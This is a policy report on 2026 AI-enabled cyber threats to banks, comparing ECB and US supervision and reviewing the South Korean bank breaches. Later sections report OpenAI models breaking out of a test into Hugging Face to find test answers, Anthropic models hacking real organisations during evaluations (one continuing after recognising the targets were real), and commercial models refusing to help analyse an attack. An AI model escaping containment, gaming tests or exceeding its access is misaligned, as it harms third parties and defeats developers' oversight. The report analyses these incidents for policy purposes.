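Hardly anyone in industry or the administration wants the cybersecurity information-sharing law to end. A White House official said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In November, 35 industry groups pressed Congress for an extension (DiMolfetta (2026), *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The groups wanted a ten-year renewal, and infrastructure operators called renewal urgent because of AI (Geller (2026), *AI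 threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The obstacle is in the Senate, where Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call (2026), *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

The law was therefore still in force in early December, but close to expiring. A bipartisan House bill introduced on 8 December would extend it to 19 March 2027, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). Paul is leaving the chair, and Democrats take over the committee next year, so a longer renewal may become easier. If the law lapses again, it will still protect information that companies shared while it was in force, but a bank's lawyers might stop new reports until Congress acts.

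Researchers who report flaws have less protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. A future administration could change that policy, and it does not stop state prosecutors from bringing charges or private companies from suing.

### Help for community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities

The June order gave CISA 30 days to issue guidance on getting security tools and powerful AI models to these three groups, but included no money for them. Under the order, the White House budget office is to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools that detect flaws, but few rural hospitals develop such tools.

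There is little public evidence that the order has directly helped small operators much. No published account shows CISA giving a community bank, rural hospital or local utility access to one of these models. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that shared findings could be especially valuable to small operators and local governments. That benefit would depend on warnings that a small organisation can understand and act on.

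CISA is also less able to help them than it was. Government Executive (2026) reported that a staffing chart submitted by a Democratic congressman at a January hearing listed 998 departures and 65 involuntary reassignments since Trump took office. In April, witnesses told Congress that the job losses and the dismantling of a council where companies and officials had worked together were directly affecting day-to-day coordination (The National CIO Review's *Congress Presses on Cyber Readiness as Threats Outpace Policy*).

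Some states have begun to act. On 10 August California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to incidents across state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator has recommended that the firms it oversees review whether they need to repair flaws faster. Unlike California's programme, which could provide direct help, this recommendation leaves a small bank to find the staff itself.

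Gold Eagle could help a community bank most by prioritising flaws in software from the bank's supplier. A hospital or water utility may have specialised equipment that it cannot patch without stopping a service, or for which no patch exists. It would then need instructions for isolating the equipment and somebody to carry them out.

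## The ECB's October 2026 deadline and the restraint of US bank regulators

Unlike Gold Eagle, which depends on volunteers, bank supervisors can require banks to act. In 2026 the European Central Bank required the euro area's largest banks to write plans against AI-assisted attacks by October. The three US federal bank regulators have comparable powers, but they set no deadline, published no formal expectations about AI hacking and left examiners to raise the subject with individual banks.

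### What the ECB asked for in May

Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, gave an early version of the ECB's position in a 13 May interview, *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (ECB, 2026). He called Mythos Preview "a game-changer in cybersecurity". Like FS-ISAC in April, he wanted banks to stop putting off minor flaws, which he said they had to fix "right away". He told banks to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had, and to watch what banks with access to Mythos were choosing to fix.

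Euro-area banks had no such access. Elderson said this was "not an excuse for inaction" (Insurance Journal, 2026). His argument holds for patches that suppliers have already published, which a bank can install without any AI model, but it is weaker for flaws in a bank's own code, which a less capable model might miss.

The ECB called banks to a meeting on 26 May. Two days earlier, Bloomberg's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) quoted Elderson as saying that the ECB had raised the problems with banks for years, but that "they need to be dealt with faster".

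*Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (Elderson, 2026), a speech given on 3 June, gives some idea of how slow the repairs had been. It describes a 2024 exercise that tested how 109 banks would respond to a severe cyberattack and recover from it. The ECB examined 28 of them more thoroughly. By June 2026 banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the weaknesses the ECB found. This is progress, as Elderson said, but more than a quarter of the weaknesses were still open about two years later, even though the ECB was following them up.

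### The plan due on 31 October

On 7 July, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, made the demand formally in a letter to chief executives, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). Each bank had to assess how the new threat affected it and submit an action plan by 31 October. The plan had to list concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable.

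Buch asked banks only for the plan by 31 October, although American Banker's headline for *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) gave that date as the deadline for fixing AI cyber gaps. Banks propose their own dates for most of the work, but she wanted them to deal "without delay" with weaknesses that ECB staff had already found in inspections and in the 2024 exercise.

For the short term, Buch told banks to first protect the systems they expose to the internet, including outside and open-source software, and to prepare for more frequent patching in larger volumes, which requires enough staff and contracts that oblige suppliers to make emergency changes quickly. Banks should also improve their monitoring and check whether their suppliers are ready. Over the longer term, they should replace unsupported systems, divide their networks and rehearse for attacks that use zero-days or disable a cloud provider.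 Buch also suggested that banks could reconsider their lending policies, presumably because a borrower that suffers a serious hack may be unable to repay.

Like the British authorities in May, Buch did not say how many days a repair may take. She asked banks to make repairs quickly and in order of risk while keeping services stable, whereas Elderson had told them to fix every minor flaw at once. Her approach is more practical, because a bank that treats every flaw as an emergency cannot put the dangerous ones first.

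In return, the ECB moved its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to give banks more time to deal with the new threat, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Buch also offered to consider postponing inspections, and repairs in unrelated areas, for individual banks. This relief probably helped, because the staff who answer supervisors' questions about IT often have to organise the patching too. But moving the questionnaire also left the ECB without its usual yearly answers on IT risk during the months when the threat was changing fastest.

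### Which banks had to comply, and what the ECB can enforce

The letter went to "significant institutions", the roughly 110 banking groups that the ECB supervises directly. Most have more than €30 billion in assets, and a few qualify for other reasons, such as being among the largest in a small country. Pape points out that they include the European units of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Goldman's bank in Frankfurt therefore had to give the ECB a plan, while the Federal Reserve required nothing similar from its parent in New York. Such units commonly share systems with the rest of their group, so the Frankfurt bank's plan may also lead to changes in New York.

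Smaller euro-area banks did not have to send the ECB a plan, but some of their national supervisors were also pressing banks harder on security. *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, names Germany's BaFin as one such supervisor. It calls the ECB's letter the "most direct expression" so far of supervisors' concern about AI in European banking.

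The letter is based on DORA, the EU's binding law on banks' operational resilience, and creates no new law. Buch offers the specific actions in the letter's annex "for consideration". Elderson similarly said that a bank can ignore the good practices the ECB recommends and still comply fully with the law, provided that its own methods suit its risks. A bank therefore has some freedom over what its plan contains, but in practice it has little choice about sending one.

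Buch names no penalty for missing the deadline. The first consequence would be pressure from the bank's Joint Supervisory Team, the ECB and national staff assigned to it. If that failed, the ECB could issue a binding decision ordering the bank to produce the plan or correct a weakness. A bank that breaks such a decision faces a periodic penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. The ECB can also require a bank with poorly controlled risks to hold more capital, which would give its shareholders a reason to want the weakness repaired.

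The ECB has gone through these steps before, over climate risk. It told banks to assess their exposure by March 2023 and issued binding decisions to some that fell behind. In November 2025 it announced its first penalty of this kind, €187,650 against the Spanish bank ABANCA. Missing an ECB deadline can therefore lead to a penalty, but this one came more than two and a half years after the original date, whereas open-weight models took about four months to come close to Mythos Preview.

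### What was known after the deadline

By early December the ECB had said little about the banks' plans. On 9 November it told euro-area finance ministers that it was assessing the plans and would share good practices with the industry, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Buch gave much the same account in a speech on 7 December, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. The ECB does not appear to have published the number of late or inadequate plans, or any sanction against a bank for submitting one.

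The ECB did publish worrying results from its annual review of banks. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported on 20 November that the review had found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. A thorough inspection of any large bank will find something wrong, so the 92 percent is less serious than the poor scores, which reflect the supervisor's judgement of how well a bank controls its risks.

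These results are evidence that the ECB had reason to demand plans from every large bank, not just from a few that lagged behind. They do not measure the effect of the October deadline, because most of the review's work was probably done before the plans arrived, and a plan submitted on 31 October could not have changed much by 20 November.

The ECB says in *Priorities & risks*, which sets out its priorities for 2027 to 2029, that it will next ask banks with unresolved material shortcomings to step up their repairs. Banks depend on suppliers to carry out many of the promises in their plans. The three EU authorities that oversee critical suppliers under DORA have begun asking those suppliers how they identify and reduce AI-related risks, and will use the answers to plan their oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent, detect and manage AI*.

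### Why American regulators set no formal expectations

In early December, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC still had no formal expectations about AI hacking, although the FDIC had started to consider how its examinations should change.

The three agencies do not appear to have jointly explained their restraint. One likely reason for it is that American banks already have a binding duty that covers part of the problem. The agencies' 2001 security standards require every bank to have a written programme to protect customer information and to adjust it when technology or outside threats change. A bank that ignored AI-assisted hacking would arguably be breaking those standards. But the standards focus on protecting customers' data, and cover how quickly a bank must restore payments after an attack in much less detail.

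The agencies had also been moving away from detailed instructions. In August 2025 their joint council retired the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool, a questionnaire that many small banks had used to judge their own defences, and directed them to general frameworks from NIST and CISA. Under the agencies' 2021 rule, guidance on AI hacking would not have had the force of law, but some banks would still have treated it as binding, a practice the agencies' current leaders want to reduce.

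Uncertainty about the technology also contributed to the regulators' restraint. In 2026 the agencies revised their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank makes bad decisions because it relies on a faulty model, such as one that misjudges which borrowers will repay. They left out generative AI and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, on the grounds that these systems were new and changing quickly. Including them would have given banks more guidance on controlling their own AI, but none on how quickly to repair flaws that someone else's AI might find.

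New York's state regulator showed that American authorities could issue guidance quickly. On 21 May it urged the firms it oversees to ensure their security programmes promptly flag weaknesses that frontier models could exploit (Jarvis, 2026, *NY Cautions Banks About Cyber Risks From Advanced AI*). The regulator supervises state-chartered banks and many foreign banks' New York branches, but not national banks such as JPMorgan Chase and Citibank, which the OCC supervises.

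### Bowman's speech and the examiners' questions

On 29 September, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked banks to actively manage the risk of AI hacking and called for oversight fitted to each bank's size.

Matching oversight to a bank's size makes sense up to a point. Requiring a community bank to build the kind of security team JPMorgan has would only produce paperwork. But attackers can use the same AI model against either bank, so if lighter oversight means accepting weaker protection, it leaves the easiest targets exposed.

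Regulators can avoid this by asking less of small banks and more of their suppliers. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 already lets the federal agencies examine companies that run important systems for banks. Examining one supplier that serves several hundred community banks could do more good than sending a letter to each bank.

In October, examiners mostly asked banks about their own AI agents. Data Governance Signal reported on 13 October that supervisors in the United States, Britain and the EU were pressing lenders on how they limit, audit and switch off these agents. The questions bear on hacking because an intruder who takes control of an agent can use whatever access the bank has given it. An agent that can read customer records and send payments is a more valuable target than one that can only draft letters. An audit trail helps the bank find out what a hijacked agent did, and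 a way to turn it off limits the damage.

Examiners can put such questions to a bank months before a formal rule would reach it, and they can follow up on a vague answer. But the public cannot see which banks examiners questioned or how the examiners responded to bad answers, and a bank that has not yet been examined may not know what to prepare. On 3 December the FDIC sought comment on overhauling its examinations of banks' technology to deal with AI agents, quantum computing and suppliers. The request places no duty on banks, but it suggests that the FDIC no longer considers its existing examinations adequate.

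### The higher bar for supervisory criticism

Flexible supervision works only if examiners can act on what they find. They usually do so by issuing a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written finding of a weakness that the bank's board must correct. If the bank does not correct it, the regulator can issue a formal order, which is usually public, and then impose fines. Since late 2025, the three agencies have tried to limit these findings to weaknesses that threaten a bank's finances.

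In principles published in November 2025, the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not to focus too much on procedures and documentation. The month before, the OCC and the FDIC had proposed a rule to limit when examiners can issue a matter requiring attention. Examiners could issue one for a practice that departs from prudent standards only if it has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at risk. They could also issue one for a breach of banking law. Examiners could mention lesser weaknesses as "observations", but could not require the bank to draw up a plan for fixing them.

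The regulators mainly argue that examiners had been producing too many findings about process and missing the risks that bring banks down. Their best example is Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times the average for similar banks. Yet it failed because rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds and because most of its deposits were uninsured and could be withdrawn within hours. If every weakness gets the same kind of warning, a board may not notice which one could make the bank fail.

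Critics conclude from the same failure that examiners needed to follow up harder, and that a higher bar for issuing findings would have made things worse. Some of the 31 findings did concern the bank's management of its liquidity, and supervisors were slow to make the bank fix the problems. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who held Bowman's post before her, warned in November 2025 that weakening supervision would make it harder for examiners to act before it was too late. Around the same time, the Federal Reserve was planning to cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026.

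In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, demanded that the regulators scrap the policies.

The new approach is hard to apply to cybersecurity. A slow patching process costs a bank almost nothing until somebody exploits an unpatched flaw, so an examiner may struggle to show that it threatens the bank's finances. Elderson gives the example of a 2023 ransomware attack on the New York operation of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The parent bank had plenty of money, but the attack disrupted settlement of US government bond trades, and the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick to meet its obligations.

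A cyber weakness can still pass the test if an attack through it could plausibly stop a bank from making payments for several days, because an examiner can argue that customers would leave and that material financial harm would follow. Frontier models strengthen that argument by making such an attack more likely. The policies are more likely to discourage criticism of ordinary failings, such as an incomplete software inventory or a 40-day repair time. Buch asked every large euro-area bank to include those weaknesses in its plan.

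### Weighing the two approaches

| | ECB | Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC |
|---|---|---|
| Published demand about AI-assisted hacking | Action plan by 31 October 2026 | None |
| Banks it applies to | About 110 of the largest | No separate demand; ordinary examinations cover all banks |
| Existing law behind it | DORA | General duty to operate soundly, and security standards for customer information |
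| Comparison between banks | Side-by-side review of all the plans | None published |
| If a bank does too little | Pressure from its supervisory team, then a binding decision and penalties | A finding, if the weakness is serious enough, then an order and fines |

The two regulators differ less than their public statements suggest. The ECB is also simplifying its supervision, and Elderson accepted in May that banks sometimes felt obliged to follow its non-binding guides. ECB staff are now taking training on the difference between binding rules and non-binding guides. Both authorities worry about imposing too much process on banks, but the ECB decided that AI-assisted hacking justified asking all the large banks it supervises for the same document at the same time.

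The best argument for a fixed date is that it forces a bank's board to decide how much to spend. A security chief who has been asking for more engineers for years can point out that the supervisor will read the bank's plan. Large euro-area banks can generally afford the spending, since they have been paying out around half of their profits in dividends and share buybacks, according to the ECB. A common date also lets the ECB compare all the plans at once and see, for example, whether 50 banks are relying on the same supplier for emergency repairs in the same week.

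Banks may get better at writing plans than at repairing software. Suppose one bank submits 80 polished pages but takes 43 days to install an urgent patch, while another submits ten plain pages and takes five days. A reviewer who compares only the documents may prefer the first bank, although the second is much safer. DORA gives the ECB the power to guard against this by checking repair times and testing defences. Following up on the plans with these checks will matter more than having every bank meet the October deadline.

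A deadline could also push banks into hasty patching that causes outages. Sam Woods, who ran Britain's PRA, told banks in the spring to expect "quite significant disruption" from frontier models and called AI-driven patching the leading cause of recent outages at British banks, according to the newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief. The report is second-hand and gives no figures, but it fits the Bank of England's concern that faster patching could itself become a systemic risk. The objection applies more to Elderson's earlier call to fix even minor flaws right away than to the ECB's letter, since Buch set no deadline for installing patches and told banks to keep services stable.

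Supporters of the American approach can point out that banks already have strong reasons to act. In a survey that Elderson cites, published before Mythos Preview appeared, 86 percent of banks' chief risk officers named cybersecurity and technology among their top priorities for the year, against 62 percent for credit risk. The largest American banks also sped up their patching in the spring without any published demand from a regulator. But those banks had Mythos to find their vulnerabilities and the money and engineers to fix them, so their behaviour is little evidence of how a regional bank without any of these would act.

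Weak banks are the hardest for both systems to oversee. Elderson acknowledged that some banks were still poorly prepared and that small and medium-sized banks may find it harder to pay for the work. The ECB's letter covers only banks large enough for the ECB to supervise directly. American examiners can reach banks of any size, but the higher bar for findings, a smaller staff at the Federal Reserve and Bowman's emphasis on size make it easier for a small bank with ordinary failings to escape pressure.

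Incident counts will not easily show which approach works better. The cyberattacks banks reported to the ECB rose sharply until the end of 2024, then fell when DORA changed the reporting thresholds, so Elderson warns that the later figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. He also notes that no cyberattack has yet threatened the survival of a major bank, and credits years of work by banks and supervisors. But banks in countries with very different supervisors have survived too. Repair times would be a better measure, but neither the ECB nor the American agencies publish them for the banks they supervise.

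## AI-assisted break-ins in 2026 and the international response

When the ECB asked banks for plans in July, it was preparing them mostly for attacks that had not yet happened. By the October deadline, somebody using AI had broken into several South Korean banks. During tests run by OpenAI and Anthropic, AI models had also hacked organisations they were not meant to attack. Governments need different ways to prevent deliberate attacks by criminals and accidental ones that happen when developers lose control of a test.

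| Incident | When | Who or what was behind it | Did it reach banks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of three Claude models | From April | Anthropic and a testing partner, by mistake | No known bank, though Anthropic did not name the victims |
| Australian government health statistics portal | June | An OpenAI agent, according to Australia | No |
| Hugging Face, an AI platform | July | OpenAI's models, which broke out of a test | No |
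| South Korean financial firms | From late September | Probably a person in China, in at least some cases | Yes |

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The first breach came to light on 30 September at Shinhan Bank, where it affected about 25,000 customers. KB Kookmin, Hana and BNK Busan banks reported breaches within days. Claims Journal's *Korea Orders Security Checks After Finance-Sector Data Leaks* (2026) reported that about 40,000 customers were affected at Yegaram, a savings bank. The thieves took names, phone numbers, incomes, loan limits and some national identification numbers, according to *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks* (Lee, 2026). A fraudster who knows a customer's income and loan limit can pose convincingly as a loan adviser.

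The American security company CrowdStrike found computers that the attacker had used, and described them on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The computers held records of the attacker's AI sessions. The attacker had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ARTEX, a free AI agent that a Chinese engineer had published for testing networks. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike had "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

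The evidence about the attacker's identity is weaker. In one session the user asked Claude to write a CV for a 26-year-old in Guangdong province, and CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker. But a CV can contain false details, and CrowdStrike could not confirm the link, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*. A man who answered a call to the phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case.

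There is better evidence that AI did much of the work. Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. When Moon (2026) asked in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* what AI had enabled the attacker to do, Meyers answered, "All of it." CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound alarming. But CrowdStrike was an outside company and examined the attacker's own records, whereas only Anthropic had the logs of the 2025 espionage campaign.

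News reports that mention Claude Code may mislead readers about which models did the hacking, because the tool can run other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike as finding that ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model, and that the attacker ran additional Claude Code sessions on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. GLM-5.3 is the open-weight model that Epoch AI scored below Mythos Preview. The attacker therefore did not need the most capable American models, and a government review of those models would probably not have prevented the attacks.

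On 14 October regulators counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records. By early November the count had reached 40 incidents, 37 firms and more than 470,000 records, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). Thieves had also taken about 1 billion won ($745,000) from some smaller brokerages, insurers and online finance companies, though not from their customers. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since regulators had told every firm to search its systems. The authorities have not publicly attributed all 40 incidents to one attacker, so the suspect in Guangdong may not be responsible for all of them.

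Official accounts of what leaked also conflict. In October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), South Korea's main financial regulator, said the data included names and national identification numbers. The Korea Times reported in November that the data included neither. The earlier account is more credible because it matches what the banks had reported.

In several cases the intruders got in through supporting systems used by employees or loan brokers, not through the core systems that hold accounts and make payments. The attacks exposed customers to fraud but did not cause the kind of payments failure or run on deposits that most worries central banks.

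### What South Korea's authorities did

South Korea had prepared more than most countries. Since 2013 it had required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which protects core systems but makes it hard to use AI models that run on outside servers. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026), published in May, offered one-year exemptions for cyber defence in response to Mythos. Only 49 large firms could apply, and they had to report what they learned from testing their systems with AI. The commission also planned to reduce or waive penalties for minor outages caused by active patching if firms restored service promptly and protected customers. British and euro-area authorities had not offered this kind of leniency.

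Financial News (2026) reported that the Financial Supervisory Service, which examines firms, called in security chiefs on 9 September and asked for stronger defences against Mythos-level AI. The first breach came to light three weeks later.

The authorities then moved from advice to orders and threats. On 4 October President Lee Jae Myung ordered an investigation, and the FSC held an emergency meeting with the industry. According to *금융위, 연쇄 해킹사태에 全금융권 소집* (박, 2026), the FSC told firms to block outside access to their systems except where the work required it. It also said it would hold firms strictly responsible if they suffered attacks similar to ones whose details the authorities had already shared. This gives firms a strong reason to act on warnings, while treating the first victim of a new attack more leniently than firms that had been warned. Gold Eagle, the American clearinghouse,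 can send similar warnings but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them.

Inspections showed that earlier warnings had achieved little. By 8 October, regulators had checked 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 (23 percent), according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Common problems included missing patches, poor control of systems that manufacturers no longer supported, and no round-the-clock monitoring. FSC secretary general Shin Jin-chang called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements despite repeated calls for inspections. These findings are some of the best evidence from 2026 that advice alone is not enough, but they don't show how many firms broke the rules because of cost and how many because they lacked staff.

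In November the FSC began new checks at 580 firms, due to finish by the end of the month. It warned that it would hold chief executives accountable for serious failures. It also set up a task force, with members from the intelligence service and industry, to plan a replacement for network separation by March 2027. The new framework would rely more on AI defences, and the firms best able to manage the risk would switch first.

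Financial firms want the change because the current rules limit their use of advanced AI against attackers. The FSC had planned a second round of exemptions for August and September, but by 6 November it had not begun choosing the firms, according to *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026). Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Park that regulators should vary the degree of separation by each system's importance, because every new outside connection gives hackers another way in.

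The attacks support Hwang's caution. The intruders got in through systems with outside connections, while the better-separated core systems appear not to have been breached. Firms could also have fixed the missing patches and poor monitoring without a frontier model. A bank that cannot manage its existing connections is a poor candidate for more, so the plan to let the strongest firms go first is sensible if the screening is strict.

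Larger security budgets may not solve the problem either. Shinhan plans to raise its security budget from 40.6 billion won in 2026 to 115 billion in 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree*). That increase is about 74 times the total amount stolen from all the firms. But KB Kookmin, which had by then raised its count of affected customers from 119 to 2,210, expected to spend only 60 percent of its 2026 security budget. A supervisor who checks banks' budgets but not what they spend and repair could easily be misled.

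### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards removed, and they broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

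Both companies confirm the main facts of this incident, so it is better established than the identity of the Korean attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several passwords or keys. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform, but was still checking whether the agent had reached customers' data. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

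Accounts differ on who noticed the attack first. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI did not know until the attack had been contained. If the sources are right, the victim's defences contained an attack that the developer's monitoring had missed, which would be a strong argument for outside checks on how developers run such tests.

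When Hugging Face staff asked American companies' commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. A bank could have the same problem in an emergency, which is another reason to keep an open-weight model as a backup.

Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI shut down the prototype, which it had never planned to release, and asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour.

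### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations. It found these break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Developers run so many tests that somebody can be harmed even at a rate this low.

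Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. The older Opus 4.7 took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of one company's real data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and used what it collected to get into a security company. An unreleased research model compromised a third company's application.

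The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and kept going. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model eventually stopped. Anthropic thinks newer models may behave better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence for that.

It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That fairly explains how they started, since people had set up the tests badly, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that a system was real.

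The first break-in happened in April, but Anthropic did not discover any of the break-ins until late July, and the first two victims it contacted had not noticed anything. Banks' reporting deadlines did not apply to Anthropic. If one of the victims had been a bank, its supervisor could have gone months without learning of the intrusion, because the bank would not have known.

### Different causes, different oversight

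Police can pursue someone who deliberately attacks a bank, and AI developers can close that person's account, but neither measure helps much when the attacker is abroad and can run an open-weight model. Governments therefore have to rely mainly on making banks harder to break into, as South Korea is trying to do.

Runaway tests are easier to regulate because the developer is a known company that controls the computers. A government could set standards for isolating the models, require live monitoring and make the developer notify victims quickly. Criminal law is poorly suited to harm that nobody intended.

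A bank's monitoring must catch an intruder whether a thief or a badly run experiment is responsible, so the bank has to defend itself against both in much the same way. Banks also face the second problem as users of AI, because an agent with access to a bank's payment systems could exceed its instructions. American examiners' questions in October dealt partly with this risk.

### Rules elsewhere in Asia and in Australia

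Other supervisors in the region had binding security rules before frontier models became good at hacking. The Monetary Authority of Singapore required banks to report a serious incident within an hour of discovering it and to be able to restore critical systems within four hours. The Reserve Bank of India set a reporting deadline of two to six hours. Both reporting deadlines are shorter than the American one of 36 hours. In Hong Kong, the Monetary Authority has had banks test their defences with simulated attacks based on real threats. Japan's Financial Services Agency issued guidelines in 2024 that separate basic measures from desirable ones.

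Australia's bank supervisor, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, required firms to report a serious incident within 72 hours, and a material security weakness within ten business days if they did not expect to fix it promptly. Under DORA, reporting threats is voluntary. A rule like Australia's might have revealed some of the weaknesses at the 130 South Korean firms before the attacks, though only those the firms knew about.

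### What international bodies can do

The International Monetary Fund warned on 13 October against "complacency" in global financial markets, citing various risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The IMF can attach conditions to its loans, but countries that do not borrow from it can ignore its advice. The same article quotes an unnamed executive at a large European bank who feared major damage to banking and markets within six months. This fear reflects the mood after the Korean attacks but is weak evidence about the risk itself.

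The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the largest economies. In 2025 it published a common format for reporting incidents, so that banks working in several countries would not need a different form for each. Countries can choose whether to adopt it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks, including principles from 2021 on keeping services running during a disruption. Its standards have no legal force until national authorities put them into their own rules.

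The G7 Cyber Expert Group advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven rich democracies and runs joint exercises to prepare for cross-border cyberattacks. In its 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity, the group suggested questions for firms and authorities to consider, but said explicitly that it was not setting regulatory expectations.

These bodies can help supervisors share warnings and copy rules that work, but they cannot order a bank to install a patch or a developer to contain a test. Membership also limits their role in the South Korean case. China and South Korea both belong to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee, but neither belongs to the G7. None of these bodies can make Chinese police investigate the suspect in Guangdong, so South Korea would have to ask Beijing for help.

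## Proposals for binding law on AI developers in autumn 2026

International bodies can only advise AI developers, but some governments have passed binding laws. By autumn 2026, laws on frontier AI were in force in the European Union and California, and New York had passed one. In Washington, members of both parties and the AI developer Anthropic were proposing federal law. The proposals differed in how much they would require of developers and in whether they would apply when a criminal uses a model to hack a bank.

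### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the serious risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

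A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the act. It lists cyber offence, which includes finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. If a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, its developer must make a first report within two days. Signing is optional and Meta refused, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the act in another way.

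Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The act offers less protection against accidents during development, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission can also withdraw a model only within the EU, so a criminal elsewhere could still use it to attack a bank in Frankfurt after the bank's own engineers had lost access to it.

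### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Several federal proposals copy the law's definitions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere.

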